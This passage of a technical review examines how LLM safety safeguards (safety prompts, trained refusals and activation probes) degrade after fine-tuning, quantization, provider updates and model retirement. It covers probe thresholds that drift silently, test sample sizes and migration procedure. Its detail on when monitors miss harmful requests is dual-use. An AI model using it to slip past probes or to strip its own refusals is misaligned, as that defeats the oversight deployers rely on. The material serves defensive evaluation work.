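| Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe-trained model | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Fine-tuning on harmless conversations alone undid the repair, but it barely affected the original model. Three other probe-trained versions also lost their safety. The damaged model had scored 0.76 before its repair, and the harmless tuning seems to have returned it to roughly that level. The researchers suggest that the repair was a small weight update that further tuning easily overrode, but they haven't tested this.

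The result fits the idea that late, narrow safety training only overlays older behaviour and is easily removed, while the safety from a developer's full training is harder to remove. It is not a clean test, because the two models differed in more than the size and timing of their safety training. The repaired model almost never refused outright. It tended instead to reinterpret the request, in one case answering a question about bombs with a recipe for fajitas, or to produce empty or garbled text. Training on four hundred clear, relevant answers could easily remove these evasions without affecting a plain refusal. This would also help explain why purely harmless data did more damage to the repaired model than any mixture with harmful data.

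The experiment also doesn't show that full safety training survives training on harmless data in general, since training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all of Cao and colleagues' main models. The harmless conversations in this experiment came from Magpie, a dataset generated with safety-trained models, so they may have changed Llama's behavior less than Alpaca would have.

Durability also depends on the kind of change. Suppressing the refusal direction again raised the original Llama's harm score from 0.09 to 0.76, but moved the scores of the models trained with continuously updated probes by at most 0.07. Harmless tuning, however, undid the safety of these repaired models and not that of the original Llama.

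It is unknown whether a distilled safety prompt would survive fine-tuning on harmless data. Fu and colleagues changed all the weights and used far more data than the probe study, which might make their fix more durable. But most of the difference between their prompted and unprompted models was in the first ten or so tokens of the reply, and fine-tuning on answers that always begin helpfully acts directly on those tokens.

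A written prompt has an advantage over distillation because the deployer can leave it out of fine-tuning and restore it afterwards, as Lyu and colleagues did. A deployer who plans to fine-tune a distilled model should therefore keep the original prompt and test the tuned model with and without it.

### Training safety to withstand later changes

Some researchers try to make safety sturdier before anyone alters the model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, add a short second stage after ordinary safety training. Ordinary training calculates exactly how the loss, the measure of error, changes with each weight. Their second stage uses zeroth-order optimization, which only compares the loss at two nearby settings of the weights:

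g = v × [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] ÷ 2β

Here f is the loss on safety examples, v is a random direction and β sets how far to step along it. If the loss is higher on one side, training moves the weights towards the other. Every comparison uses slightly altered weights, so the method favours weights that stay safe after small changes, such as those caused by rounding. The team concentrated these updates on the layers where noise or rounding harmed safety most.

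They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on HarmBench after several kinds of disturbance. The table shows harmful compliance:

| Disturbance | Original model | After more safety training | After the zeroth-order stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Noise in the weights | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
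| Noise in the activations | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

Most of the improvement came from 100 steps of ordinary safety training. The zeroth-order stage added at most 2.3 points, or about seven replies if the test had 300 requests, as the percentages suggest. With a different automated judge, the gain was larger for 4-bit weights and activations, where compliance fell from 25.0% to 17.7%, but a count of refusal phrases showed a slight loss under weight noise. Updating only the sensitive layers didn't always help. With 4-bit weights, updating all the layers brought compliance down to 6.7%, compared with 9.0% for the sensitive layers alone.

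The extra stage took two and a half minutes, compared with 19 for the ordinary safety training, and used a third of the memory. On average, it also protected the model better than continuing the ordinary training for the same number of steps.

Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their models afterwards, so their method remains untested against fine-tuning, which erased the probe-trained safety. Rounding and noise make small, scattered changes to the weights, whereas fine-tuning moves the weights steadily towards whatever fits the new examples. A model that stays safe under every small change to its weights can therefore still become unsafe if training moves them far enough.

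## Probes on a model's internals: whether they last longer than prompts

A deployer who doesn't trust the safety prompt or the model's trained refusals can add a probe that flags harmful requests from the model's internal activations. Software can then block a flagged request, or send it for a closer check, even if the model would have answered it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google now uses in its Gemini products. Probes are attractive partly because a request's harmfulness can often still be read from the activations of fine-tuned models that have stopped refusing.

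The deployer fits a probe to one model's activations, which change whenever the weights do. After an update, the probe usually still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, but its alarm threshold may no longer be right.

### Fitting a probe and setting its threshold

To fit a probe, the deployer runs labelled requests through the model and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers for each request. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, used 4,000 requests, half of them harmful. They rescaled each number by its average and spread, which gives a list z(x) for each request x. Logistic regression then found the weights w and the offset b that best separate the two groups. The probe's score is

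s(x) = w · z(x) + b

and a higher score means that the request looks more harmful.

The deployer also chooses a threshold, T, and the probe flags every request that scores T or above. Shire and Kim set T so that the probe flagged 1% of a separate set of harmless requests. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

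Suppose an update moves the rescaled activations for every request by the same amount, d. The new score is w · (z(x) + d) + b, which is the old score plus w · d. Every score shifts equally, so the requests stay in the same order, but some scores cross T.

The usual measure of a probe's quality, the AUC, can't detect this. It is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and only the order matters. In a hypothetical case, harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and T is 2.33:

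| Change in every score | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

### Ranking after fine-tuning and quantization

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then froze the probes and measured their AUC after twelve kinds of model update. Separate probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. The 2,520 tests covered six layers and five random seeds. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

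| Update | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Outright failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or NF4 weights | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

QLoRA trains small added matrices on a model whose weights are already stored in 4 bits. It caused the most damage, although 4-bit storage alone caused very little.

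The probes for personal information were the most fragile, with big drops in 57% of tests, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for requests to refuse. AUC understates the practical loss. With false alarms held at 1%, the share of harmful requests the probes caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points after an update.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, ran a similar test on two Qwen2.5 models and also found that fine-tuning degraded probes more than quantization did. LoRA or QLoRA training on refusals lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by 0.05 to 0.10 on average, while quantization alone lowered it by at most 0.04. But these probes used XSTest, the same set of requests on which Duan's refusal probes had barely changed, so a deployer can't assume that a type of probe that was stable in one study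 will be stable under different training.

Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail before running them on the updated model. The predictor used the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the original activations. For types of update absent from its training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.63 for the best table of past averages. Its advantage over the averages was much smaller when the model was new, which is unsurprising because the study covered only two models. A deployer with many probes could use such a ranking to decide which to retest first, but would still need to run the tests.

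### False alarms and misses at a frozen threshold

Duan's AUC results leave open what happens at the threshold a deployer has already set. Shire and Kim measured this on 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters, keeping the probe and T fixed. Their main measure is a ratio:

share of harmless requests flagged after the update ÷ share flagged before it

They calculated it on the same requests for five versions of each probe, then averaged over 1,000 random splits of the harmless requests into one part for setting T and another for testing it. A ratio of 2 means twice as many false alarms.

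They also calculated this ratio for the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which sound alarming but are harmless, such as asking how to kill a Python process. After Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the frozen probe flagged these prompts 2.178 times as often. After Mistral 7B Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe flagged them 0.265 times as often. In four later training steps of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, two openly documented model families, the ratio stayed between 0.999 and 1.142.

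The table shows the ratio for harmless requests in general, and the share of harmful requests that the probe missed:

| Update | False alarms, after ÷ before | Harmful requests missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to Instruct | 9.52 | 28.7% | 10.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 26.2% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 | 2.25 | 22.7% | 16.1% |
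| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 26.8% | 25.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised to preference training | 1.05 | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B, preference training to final | 1.06 | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised to preference training | 0.78 | 17.5% | 22.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B, preference training to final | 0.91 | 17.2% | 18.6% |

The second Mistral update is the dangerous one because the probe went from missing about a quarter of harmful requests to missing nearly two thirds, while its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. These figures are close to those for the hypothetical downward shift. A deployer watching for complaints would have noticed fewer false alarms and might have thought the probe had improved.

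With Phi, by contrast, false alarms on harmless requests in general rose by only 17% and misses fell slightly, so a check on those requests would have passed the update. The problem would affect people who ask innocent questions about alarming subjects, and a deployer would need a separate set of such questions to detect it.

Version numbers are a poor guide to how far a threshold will drift. The Mistral 7B v0.1 and v0.2 base models, which have no chat training, had a ratio of 1.01. Changes to the weights may not be the only cause of the drift. The Phi and Mistral Instruct releases also changed settings for handling position in long texts, and Llama 3.1's chat template added a default system message.

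Shire and Kim ran 18 main tests, including repeats of two updates on a second dataset. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, and fell by at least half in one. None of these probes would count as stale under Duan's criteria, which use only AUC.

The cause appears to be mostly a shift in the average score, as in the hypothetical example, together with a change in the scores' spread. Shire and Kim adjusted the old scores to match the new average and spread, and predicted the ratio to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. Adjusting only the average did so in 46.

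Changes in AUC were much smaller here than in Duan's fine-tuning tests, and Shire and Kim couldn't explain the difference. It may be due to where each study took its readings. Duan used the final token before the answer, where Cao and colleagues had found that fine-tuning weakened the harmfulness signal most. Shire and Kim averaged over the tokens of the request.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a similar drift after distillation. Probes from four base models ranked requests about as well on the DeepSeek-R1 students distilled from them as on the base models. However, at their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of one set of harmless but alarming requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the students.

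Safety training can raise a probe's false alarms more than ordinary training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA on Alpaca, which had weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' tests, and separately on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. After 25 steps, false alarms at the worst layer were 1.6 times the target with Alpaca and 21 times with PKU-SafeRLHF. Each result comes from a single training run on one model. Still, a deployer shouldn't take steady refusals as evidence that the probe still works, or a working probe as evidence that refusals have held steady.

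### What repair costs

The easiest repair is to reset the threshold. The deployer keeps the harmless requests used to set T, runs them through the new model and resets T to the score that flags 1% of them. With 1,000 stored requests, this brought the false alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases that Shire and Kim tried. It needs no new labels or retraining, but the requests must resemble the product's real traffic.

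A new threshold can't restore detection that the probe has lost. In the case where false alarms had reached 15%, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful requests before the update and 35.1% after the threshold reset. For the same update, the share caught on the second dataset fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other seven cases, the probe caught about as many harmful requests as before, or more.

If the ranking has suffered too, the deployer can try realignment, which involves running the same unlabelled requests through the old and new models and fitting a matrix A that makes the new activations approximate the old ones. The frozen probe then scores A·h instead of the new activations h. Duan tested this on 216 combinations of probe and update. Realignment repaired all 111 that needed repair, without new labels or retraining.

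Duan used a lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC. The actual recoveries were larger, and probes for harmful requests returned to an AUC of 0.954 to 0.958, slightly above the original 0.951.

Realignment doesn't reliably fix the threshold, though. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting A. One left the false alarm rate wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case, and the other did so in 13 of 27. A deployer who realigns a probe should check T afterwards.

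If other fixes fail, a deployer can train a new probe on the new model's activations. In 42 cases that Duan examined, this recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the new model still contained the information in a different form. A deployer who has kept the labelled requests can reuse them, because whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model.

### Prompts, probes and text classifiers compared

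A third option is a separate text classifier, which judges the words of a request or reply without access to the main model's activations. The three safeguards need different upkeep:

| | Safety prompt | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What transfers to another model | The wording, with an uncertain effect | Often the ranking within a family, rarely across families | The whole classifier |
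| What needs refitting | Nothing, though the wording may need changing | The threshold, and sometimes the probe | Nothing for requests; perhaps the threshold for replies |
| How failure shows | More harmful replies or needless refusals | More false alarms, or suspiciously few | Wrong flags, but not because of a new model if it reads only requests |

None of these studies tested a safety prompt and a probe on the same updates, so we still have no measurement of which lasts longer. Prompts have the clear advantage when a deployer switches model families. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose activations have the same dimensions, and the probes did no better than chance.

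Describing each request by its distance from a fixed set of example requests, measured inside each model, gave better results. In one test of detecting unsafe replies, these "anchored" probes had an average AUC of 0.95 on the model they were trained on and 0.86 on other models. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the AUC was only 0.58, but this estimate is uncertain because few of that model's replies were unsafe.

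Probes are easier to test than safety prompts. A deployer can detect a drifting threshold by counting how many stored harmless requests the probe flags, without generating or grading replies. Testing a safety prompt requires harmful requests, full replies and a reliable judge. In Shire and Kim's tests across many layers, the flag count identified 94% of the cases in which false alarms had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUC identified 2%. Counting flags on harmless requests doesn't measure how many harmful requests the probe misses, so the deployer should also keep some labelled harmful requests.

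A text classifier that reads only the user's request gives the same answer whichever model receives the request. Duan describes text classifiers as easier to reuse across models, but didn't test any. A classifier that reads the model's replies depends more on the model, because a new model may word its answers differently.

Text classifiers are updated too. Shire and Kim left successive versions of Llama Guard, Meta's text classifier, out of their main comparison because the categories of harm had changed between releases. Some classifiers are ordinary language models with a prompt telling them what to detect. Replacing the model in one of these raises the question of whether the prompt will still work, as it does with a safety prompt.

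Evidence on whether probes are more accurate than prompted models is mixed. Kramár and colleagues compared probes with prompted Gemini models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. On their weighted measure, the error was 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.6% for their chosen probe and 3.7% for the smaller Flash-Lite. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Using the probe and sending Flash only the 8% of requests for which the probe's result was uncertain gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

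In a newer comparison, the probe did much better. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe fitted to Reflection AI's Beam model with Kimi K3 reading the text. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe may have done better partly because it was trained on over a million labelled passages. To refit it for a new model, the company would have to run those passages through a model of Beam's size again, whereas the text monitor could keep working unchanged.

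## Noticing a silent failure and keeping a fix current

A silent failure is a loss of safety that the deployer's ordinary quality measures do not show. When a safety prompt stops working, the product usually keeps answering questions, its scores hold steady and few customers complain. The deployer has to test for the failure to find it, and a small test will often miss it.

### Why a failed fix goes unseen

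Harmful requests are rare in most products. Suppose a shopping assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day, two of which contain a harmful request, and its harmful compliance rate rises from 1% to 3%. On average, it will give a harmful reply every 17 days instead of every 50. Nobody could spot that change by watching the traffic. The person who gets the reply has usually asked for it, so they are unlikely to complain.

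Quality scores don't fill the gap, since some quantized models lost most of their refusals while their scores held or even improved.

The provider can also point an existing model name to a newer model, or change the software and hardware that run the model, without telling the deployer. The deployer's prompt and code stay the same in both cases.

### Faults that the provider's own tests missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes serving changes that went wrong in August and September 2025. On 5 August, Anthropic began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse. It peaked two days later, when it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at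 least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because a conversation that started on the wrong server tended to stay there.

Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. The other began when new code for choosing the next token exposed a bug in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips. The bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. The engineers had removed an older workaround that had been hiding the bug, because they believed they had fixed the cause.

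That last fault could in principle turn a refusal into compliance, since a model's first few words largely determine whether it refuses. Anthropic discusses the quality of answers but doesn't report whether this happened.

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but the reports looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. It had been running benchmarks and safety evaluations and trying changes on small groups of users first, but these tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which hid some of the damage. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

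An outside deployer would have had little chance of catching the first fault in its early weeks. About 0.8% of requests went to a faulty server, so someone who sent 50 separate test requests had a 67% chance of never reaching one. Pinning the model version wouldn't have helped either, because the version hadn't changed.

In 2026, Anthropic had similar trouble with a line it added to Claude Code's system prompt to make a wordy new model more concise. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing, and released the line with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

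Users had been complaining about Claude Code since March, mostly because of two earlier changes. While investigating, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 from one line, which Anthropic removed on 20 April. The company said it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to this prompt and keep testing the effect of individual lines.

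The 3% was a loss of coding quality, so this isn't evidence about refusals. But a deployer who edits a safety prompt can easily make the same mistake of testing the edit thoroughly on cases it doesn't affect.

### How many requests a test needs

The usual way to check for such losses is a regression test, a fixed set of cases that the deployer runs before and after a change to see what got worse. Its size matters a great deal. If a fix fails on a share p of harmful requests, and the failures are independent, the chance that n test requests all pass is

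(1 − p)ⁿ

A fix that fails 3% of the time passes 50 requests without a single failure in 0.97⁵⁰ of cases, or about 22%. The last column below gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result one time in twenty:

| Test requests | Chance of a clean result if the fix fails 1% of the time | If it fails 3% of the time | Failure rate that a clean result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
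| 50 | 61% | 22% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5% | under 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 770 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.4% |

After a model update, the deployer usually wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one, which takes more data. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two failure rates. The number of requests needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

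The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that the test wrongly reports a difference one time in twenty when the versions are equally safe. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test detects a real difference of the chosen size four times in five. To tell 1% from 3%,

n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 765

and a slightly stricter version of the formula gives just under 770. With that many requests, the deployer would expect about 8 failures on the old version and 23 on the new one.

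Sending the same requests to both versions can reduce the number of requests needed. About 390 are enough if the new version fails on everything the old one failed on, plus some more, but using the same requests does not reduce the number if the two versions' failures are unrelated.

Grading errors increase the number of requests needed. If the automated judge wrongly marks 2% of safe replies as harmful, true rates of 1% and 3% appear as roughly 3% and 5%, and telling them apart takes about 1,550 requests per version.

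A change in a prompt's effect, E, is also harder to measure than a change in the failure rate users face, r₁. Suppose the failure rate without the prompt, r₀, is 20% for both versions, and the rate with it rises from 4% to 10%. About 280 requests per version are enough to detect the rise in r₁. Detecting the fall in E from 16 points to 10 takes about 980 requests in each of four runs (both versions, with and without the prompt), because each of the four rates has its own error. A deployer with a small budget should therefore base the release decision on r₁ and use r₀ mainly to work out what went wrong.

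The 770 requests may have to cover many subjects. Split evenly over 16 areas of harm, the number in Anthropic's usage-policy tests, they leave about 48 per area. A loss limited to self-harm would then be no easier to detect than with the 50-request test. Checking each area separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 16 independent checks at the 5% level, there is a 56% chance that at least one shows a difference when nothing has changed.

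### Scores that move when nothing has changed

These calculations treat the failure rate as a fixed property of the model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the same experiment many times and found that a fine-tuned model's failure rate can depend heavily on chance events in training.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca, with the safety-related questions removed. They ran each combination with five random seeds and saved a copy after each of five passes over the data. With some extra runs, this gave 150 fine-tuned copies. They sent each copy the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, and a trained judge model counted how many it fulfilled.

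Fine-tuning made every combination more harmful than the original model, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B after four passes over Dolly fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Both runs used the same data, settings and 440 requests, so the difference of about 40 replies didn't come from the choice of test questions.

A gap that size can mislead anyone who relies on a single run. Suppose a deployer trains one model as usual and another with a protective measure, and gets 82% and 73%. The seed alone could have produced this apparent improvement. As a rough guide, a 9-point spread across five results suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. The difference between two single runs then has a margin of error of around 11 points either way, which falls to about 5 if the deployer averages five runs of each model. Most of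 the combinations varied less than this one.

Even an unchanged model can give different results each time it is tested. Fraser and colleagues tested the same models five times at a temperature of 0.7, and the fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more than the originals'. When asked for the meanest possible message about Asian students, one model rebuked the user the first time and wrote racist abuse the second time.

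The team also found that counting refusals can miss part of the change. They measured how toxic the replies were when models fulfilled requests for hate speech. Fine-tuning on Dolly made Mistral's replies more toxic on average, while Llama's stayed about as toxic as before even though it fulfilled more requests. So a model might refuse as often as before and still do more harm when it complies.

A provider's safeguards can interfere with tests of hosted models. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, its harmfulness score fell, apparently because OpenAI adds safeguards during or after customers' training. Partway through, OpenAI warned the team that it had flagged their account for generating political campaign material. The likely cause was a group of ten SORRY-Bench requests about promoting political beliefs, and the team finished the experiment without them. A deployer who plans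 to send hundreds of harmful requests to a provider should arrange this with the provider first.

None of these tests included a safety prompt, and the researchers list the system prompt as a factor they still want to study. Nobody knows whether r₁ varies between seeds as much as r₀ does. A deployer can avoid part of the problem by running the tests several times on the exact copy that will go into the product.

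### How long a pinned version lasts

Pinning means requesting an exact, dated version of a model instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a different version. It gives the deployer time to test, but only until the provider retires the pinned one.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as those for coding. Preview models may get only about two weeks, and OpenAI can shorten the notice for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for public models in *Model deprecations*. Google's recent changes have come much faster, according to its announcements collected in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

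| Model | Announced | Retired or replaced from | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days |

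OpenAI gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 half the notice period it promises for generally available models. A poster on OpenAI's developer forum complains that the two models are shutting down "without required notice".

How a provider handles requests for a retired model matters as much as the notice it gives. Anthropic's systems return an error for retired Claude models, and Google's cloud platform typically does the same for its retired versions. The product breaks, so somebody has to look at it. On the Gemini API, by contrast, Google redirects requests for many retired models to a newer one. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and by 8 October was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A deployer who had pinned 3.7 Flash and didn't read the release notes would have been running the same safety prompt on a different model within eight weeks of its release.

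The replacement can come from a different product line. Since 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to 3.8 Flash, which is also more than one generation newer. In September, Google said its 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice, but about six weeks later it announced the retirement of 2.5 Pro.

The model behind a general name such as "gemini-flash-latest" changes even more often. That name was switched to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Such a name is the worst choice for a safety prompt because the model can change on any day.

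The recommended replacement can also change while the deployer is testing it. A summer version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the suggested successor to GPT-5, but by November the suggestion had changed to GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that had started testing early would have had to repeat some of its work.

Fine-tuned models are harder to replace. OpenAI retires them along with the model they were built on, and from 6 January 2027 its self-serve customers can't create new ones. A deployer who built safe behaviour into a fine-tuned OpenAI model will have to recreate that behaviour elsewhere or put it back into a prompt. OpenAI also scheduled its tools for storing prompts and running evaluations to shut down on 30 November 2026, so deployers who kept their safety tests there needed to move them.

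The same model can have different retirement dates depending on which company sells it. Microsoft sets retirement at 18 months after launch and makes the replacement available for testing about 90 days before retirement. Amazon and Google set their own dates for some of the Claude models they host. Deployers who download open weights can keep a version for as long as they like, though they also have to keep the software around it stable.

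Answers from hosted models are becoming harder to reproduce exactly. Researchers often set the temperature to zero so that a model gives nearly the same answer each time. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its October 2026 interface, and Google has deprecated it for Gemini. Deployers on these services will need to run each request several times and check how much the answers vary.

### Upkeep, step by step

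A deployer who wants to keep a safety prompt through a change of model can follow this procedure:

1. Pin the current model by its dated name. Save the name together with the exact prompt, the settings and the version of the judge that grades replies. Check the shutdown date, which OpenAI's interface can now report for each model.
2. Run the safety set four times, on the old and new models, with and without the safety prompt. Include long conversations as well as single messages.
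3. Run a set of harmless requests in the same four conditions, with plenty that sound alarming, and count the refusals.
4. Have people read a sample of the replies from each run, in case the judge handles the new model's wording differently.
5. If the new model does worse with the prompt in place, revise the wording. Use half of the requests while revising and keep the other half for the final test. Otherwise the new wording may suit only the cases that inspired it.
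6. Rerun everything with the final wording, including the ordinary quality tests.
7. Move a small share of users to the new model first. Keep the old model and the old prompt together, so that engineers can switch back to both at once.

Deployers can use the four runs in the second step to help choose which repair to try. If r₀ has risen and the prompt still prevents a similar share of failures, stronger or more specific wording may be enough. If r₀ is steady but r₁ has risen, the model has become less responsive to the prompt, and a different kind of safeguard, such as a separate classifier, may be a better use of time. Deployers who already run a probe need to reset its threshold during the same migration.

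Deployers can switch back to an old model only until it is retired. Opus 4.5, for example, will be unavailable on the Claude API after 22 January 2027. A deployer who starts testing its replacement in the final week cannot switch back if a problem appears after that date.

Running the tests is cheap. Sending 770 harmful and 770 harmless requests in each of the four conditions produces 6,160 replies. If each uses 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output, the total is about $74 at the price of Google's Gemini 4 Neon ($3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens). Running everything five times would come to around $370, plus the cost of the judge. People's time costs more. Reading a tenth of one set of replies at a minute each takes about ten hours, and someone also has to write the requests.

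*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes what such work involved at Tursio, whose product turns plain-language questions into database searches. Each customer question triggers 33 calls to a language model on average. Tursio built its prompts in 2023 for GPT-4-32k and moved to GPT-4.5-preview when OpenAI announced the older model's retirement. OpenAI then retired GPT-4.5-preview with three months' notice, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.1.

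The old prompts passed all of Tursio's tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Many of the failures involved requirements the prompts hadn't stated. For example, GPT-4.1 often failed to sort results by date for questions about a trend "over time", because the prompts hadn't told it to. This fits the finding that performance drops more on unwritten requirements than on written ones when a model changes. The engineers rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and examples, expanding some from a few lines to a page, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test.

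For later migrations, the company wrote 110 questions based on real customer use, sorted into easy, moderate and hard. It runs these on the new model, uses the developer's prompting guide to rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeats until everything passes. Then it runs the older regression tests, and if any fail, it goes back and adds more questions. The first migration took a couple of months, and the company says this routine cut the work to a couple of weeks.

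The paper comes from the company that makes the product, and its tests measure whether searches are correct, not whether responses are harmful. A safety migration could take longer because its failures are rarer and harder to grade. Even with a perfect score on 110 safety requests, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.7%. Still, the difference between months and weeks matters given the notice periods. A two-month migration barely fits within Anthropic's 60 days, and a two-week migration would use up all the notice that Google gave for Gemini 4 Argon.

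Software can speed up the search for differences. *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024), from Adobe and the University of Illinois, describes an early tool for comparing two models' answers side by side. Users can set a tolerance to hide score differences too small to matter. They can also state what they care about, and GPT-4 describes how the two sets of answers differ in that respect.

Twelve people with experience writing prompts tried the tool. In timed sessions, they found 165 errors the researchers had planted when they used it, and 86 when they used a spreadsheet. Those who used the tool to adapt a prompt from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3 8B tried more versions (4.55 on average, compared with 2.6) and ended up with better scores.

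For safety work, the tool's main weakness is that it misses many examples of an error type it has already described. In an artificial test, 69% of the answers it flagged contained the error, but it flagged only 38% of all the answers that contained it. That balance is reasonable for polishing summaries but would be poor for counting harmful replies, where missed cases matter most. The scores that improved were also BERTScores, which don't measure refusals.

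Testing should continue after release because serving faults can appear at any time. A deployer could send 50 harmful requests a day to the live product and pool the results. It would have 770 results within 16 days, enough to detect a rise in harmful replies from 1% to 3% about four times in five. The requests should rotate, since repeating the same 50 would reveal little about how the product handles others. If the deployer runs a fresh significance test each morning at the 5% level, it will get a false alarm every few weeks, so a stricter level or a second check is sensible before anyone rewrites the prompt.

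When a live test finds a problem, the deployer may want to correct conversations already under way. On 3 December 2026, Google added a way to do this, as a preview for three Gemini 4 models. It lets software send new system instructions in the middle of a conversation.

### Certified limits on updates

Retesting would be less of a burden if a mathematical proof could guarantee in advance that an update was safe. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does this for some models and properties.

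Their idea is to find a region T around the current weights in which a chosen property always holds. Let φ(θ′, x, y) measure how badly a model with weights θ′ does on an input x with correct answer y. The region counts as safe if, for every θ′ in T,

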